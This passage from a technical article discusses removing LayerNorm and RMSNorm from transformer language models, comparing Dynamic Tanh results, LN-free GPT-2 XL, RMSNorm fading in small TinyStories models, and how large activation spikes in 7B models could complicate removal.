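The results with gating also fit this explanation. With gated attention, DyT trained stably at a learning rate of 0.0043 and did best at 0.002, four times the rate it could use without gating. Qiu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the gate's ability to rescale, which DyT lacks, but the higher learning rate may account for some of the reduction.

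The groups also differed in experience and expectations. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun worked on both DyT and the study by Sun and colleagues, so Sun's team probably knew how to tune DyT. Qiu and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that models need norms in order to rescale, which predicts that DyT should do worse. They did search for a good learning rate, but a new method usually has other settings that matter.

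Even if DyT matches RMSNorm, a linear step might not. Baroni and colleagues cite DyT as confirmation that language models can work without LayerNorm, but note that it is still nonlinear. Unlike their own models, DyT also limits the logits that a very long vector can produce, because tanh never exceeds 1. This rules out losses in the millions like those of LN-free GPT-2 XL.

### Larger models and RMSNorm

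GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019. Current language models differ from it in ways that could make removing LayerNorm harder. Baroni, Khara and colleagues list three open questions in their ICLR presentation slides: whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models, why LN-free models are overconfident, and what makes the removal process unstable.

The amount of data needed is unlikely to be the obstacle to removing LayerNorm from larger models. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but removal took only 2.6 times as many tokens. Stability is a bigger concern, because the larger GPT-2 models needed extensive and expensive tuning.

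Kanavalau and colleagues have tested removing RMSNorm, but only in models with 1 to 30 million parameters, which they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept RMSNorm fully active for the first 5 percent of training, then faded it out over the rest. Fading all but the final norm raised the loss by about 1.5 percent in the three smaller models and by 0.7 percent in the largest. Fading the final norm as well raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent, excluding one run that went badly wrong.

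These results suggest that RMSNorm is no harder to remove than LayerNorm, which makes sense because both do the same division. Removing it made the largest of these models generate text up to 18 percent faster, once the constants had been merged into the neighbouring weights. But Kanavalau and colleagues caution that they did not test the extreme activations found in large modern models.

Those activations could make the norms much harder to remove than they were in GPT-2. The standard seven-billion-parameter model trained by Sun and colleagues had an activation of 3,818. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, that value alone produces a scale of about 60, whereas the average scale in Llama 2 7B, which has the same width, is about 0.7. If ordinary tokens have similar scales in the two models, dividing by a constant that suits them would leave the token with the spike more than 80 times too long,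 compared with about nine times in GPT-2 Medium. Fine-tuning would have to eliminate the spike before the norms could be removed, or give that token its own constant.

A model without spikes, such as Qwen3-Next, might be easier to start with. Its outlier dimension could even help if it is steady enough to keep the scale nearly constant.
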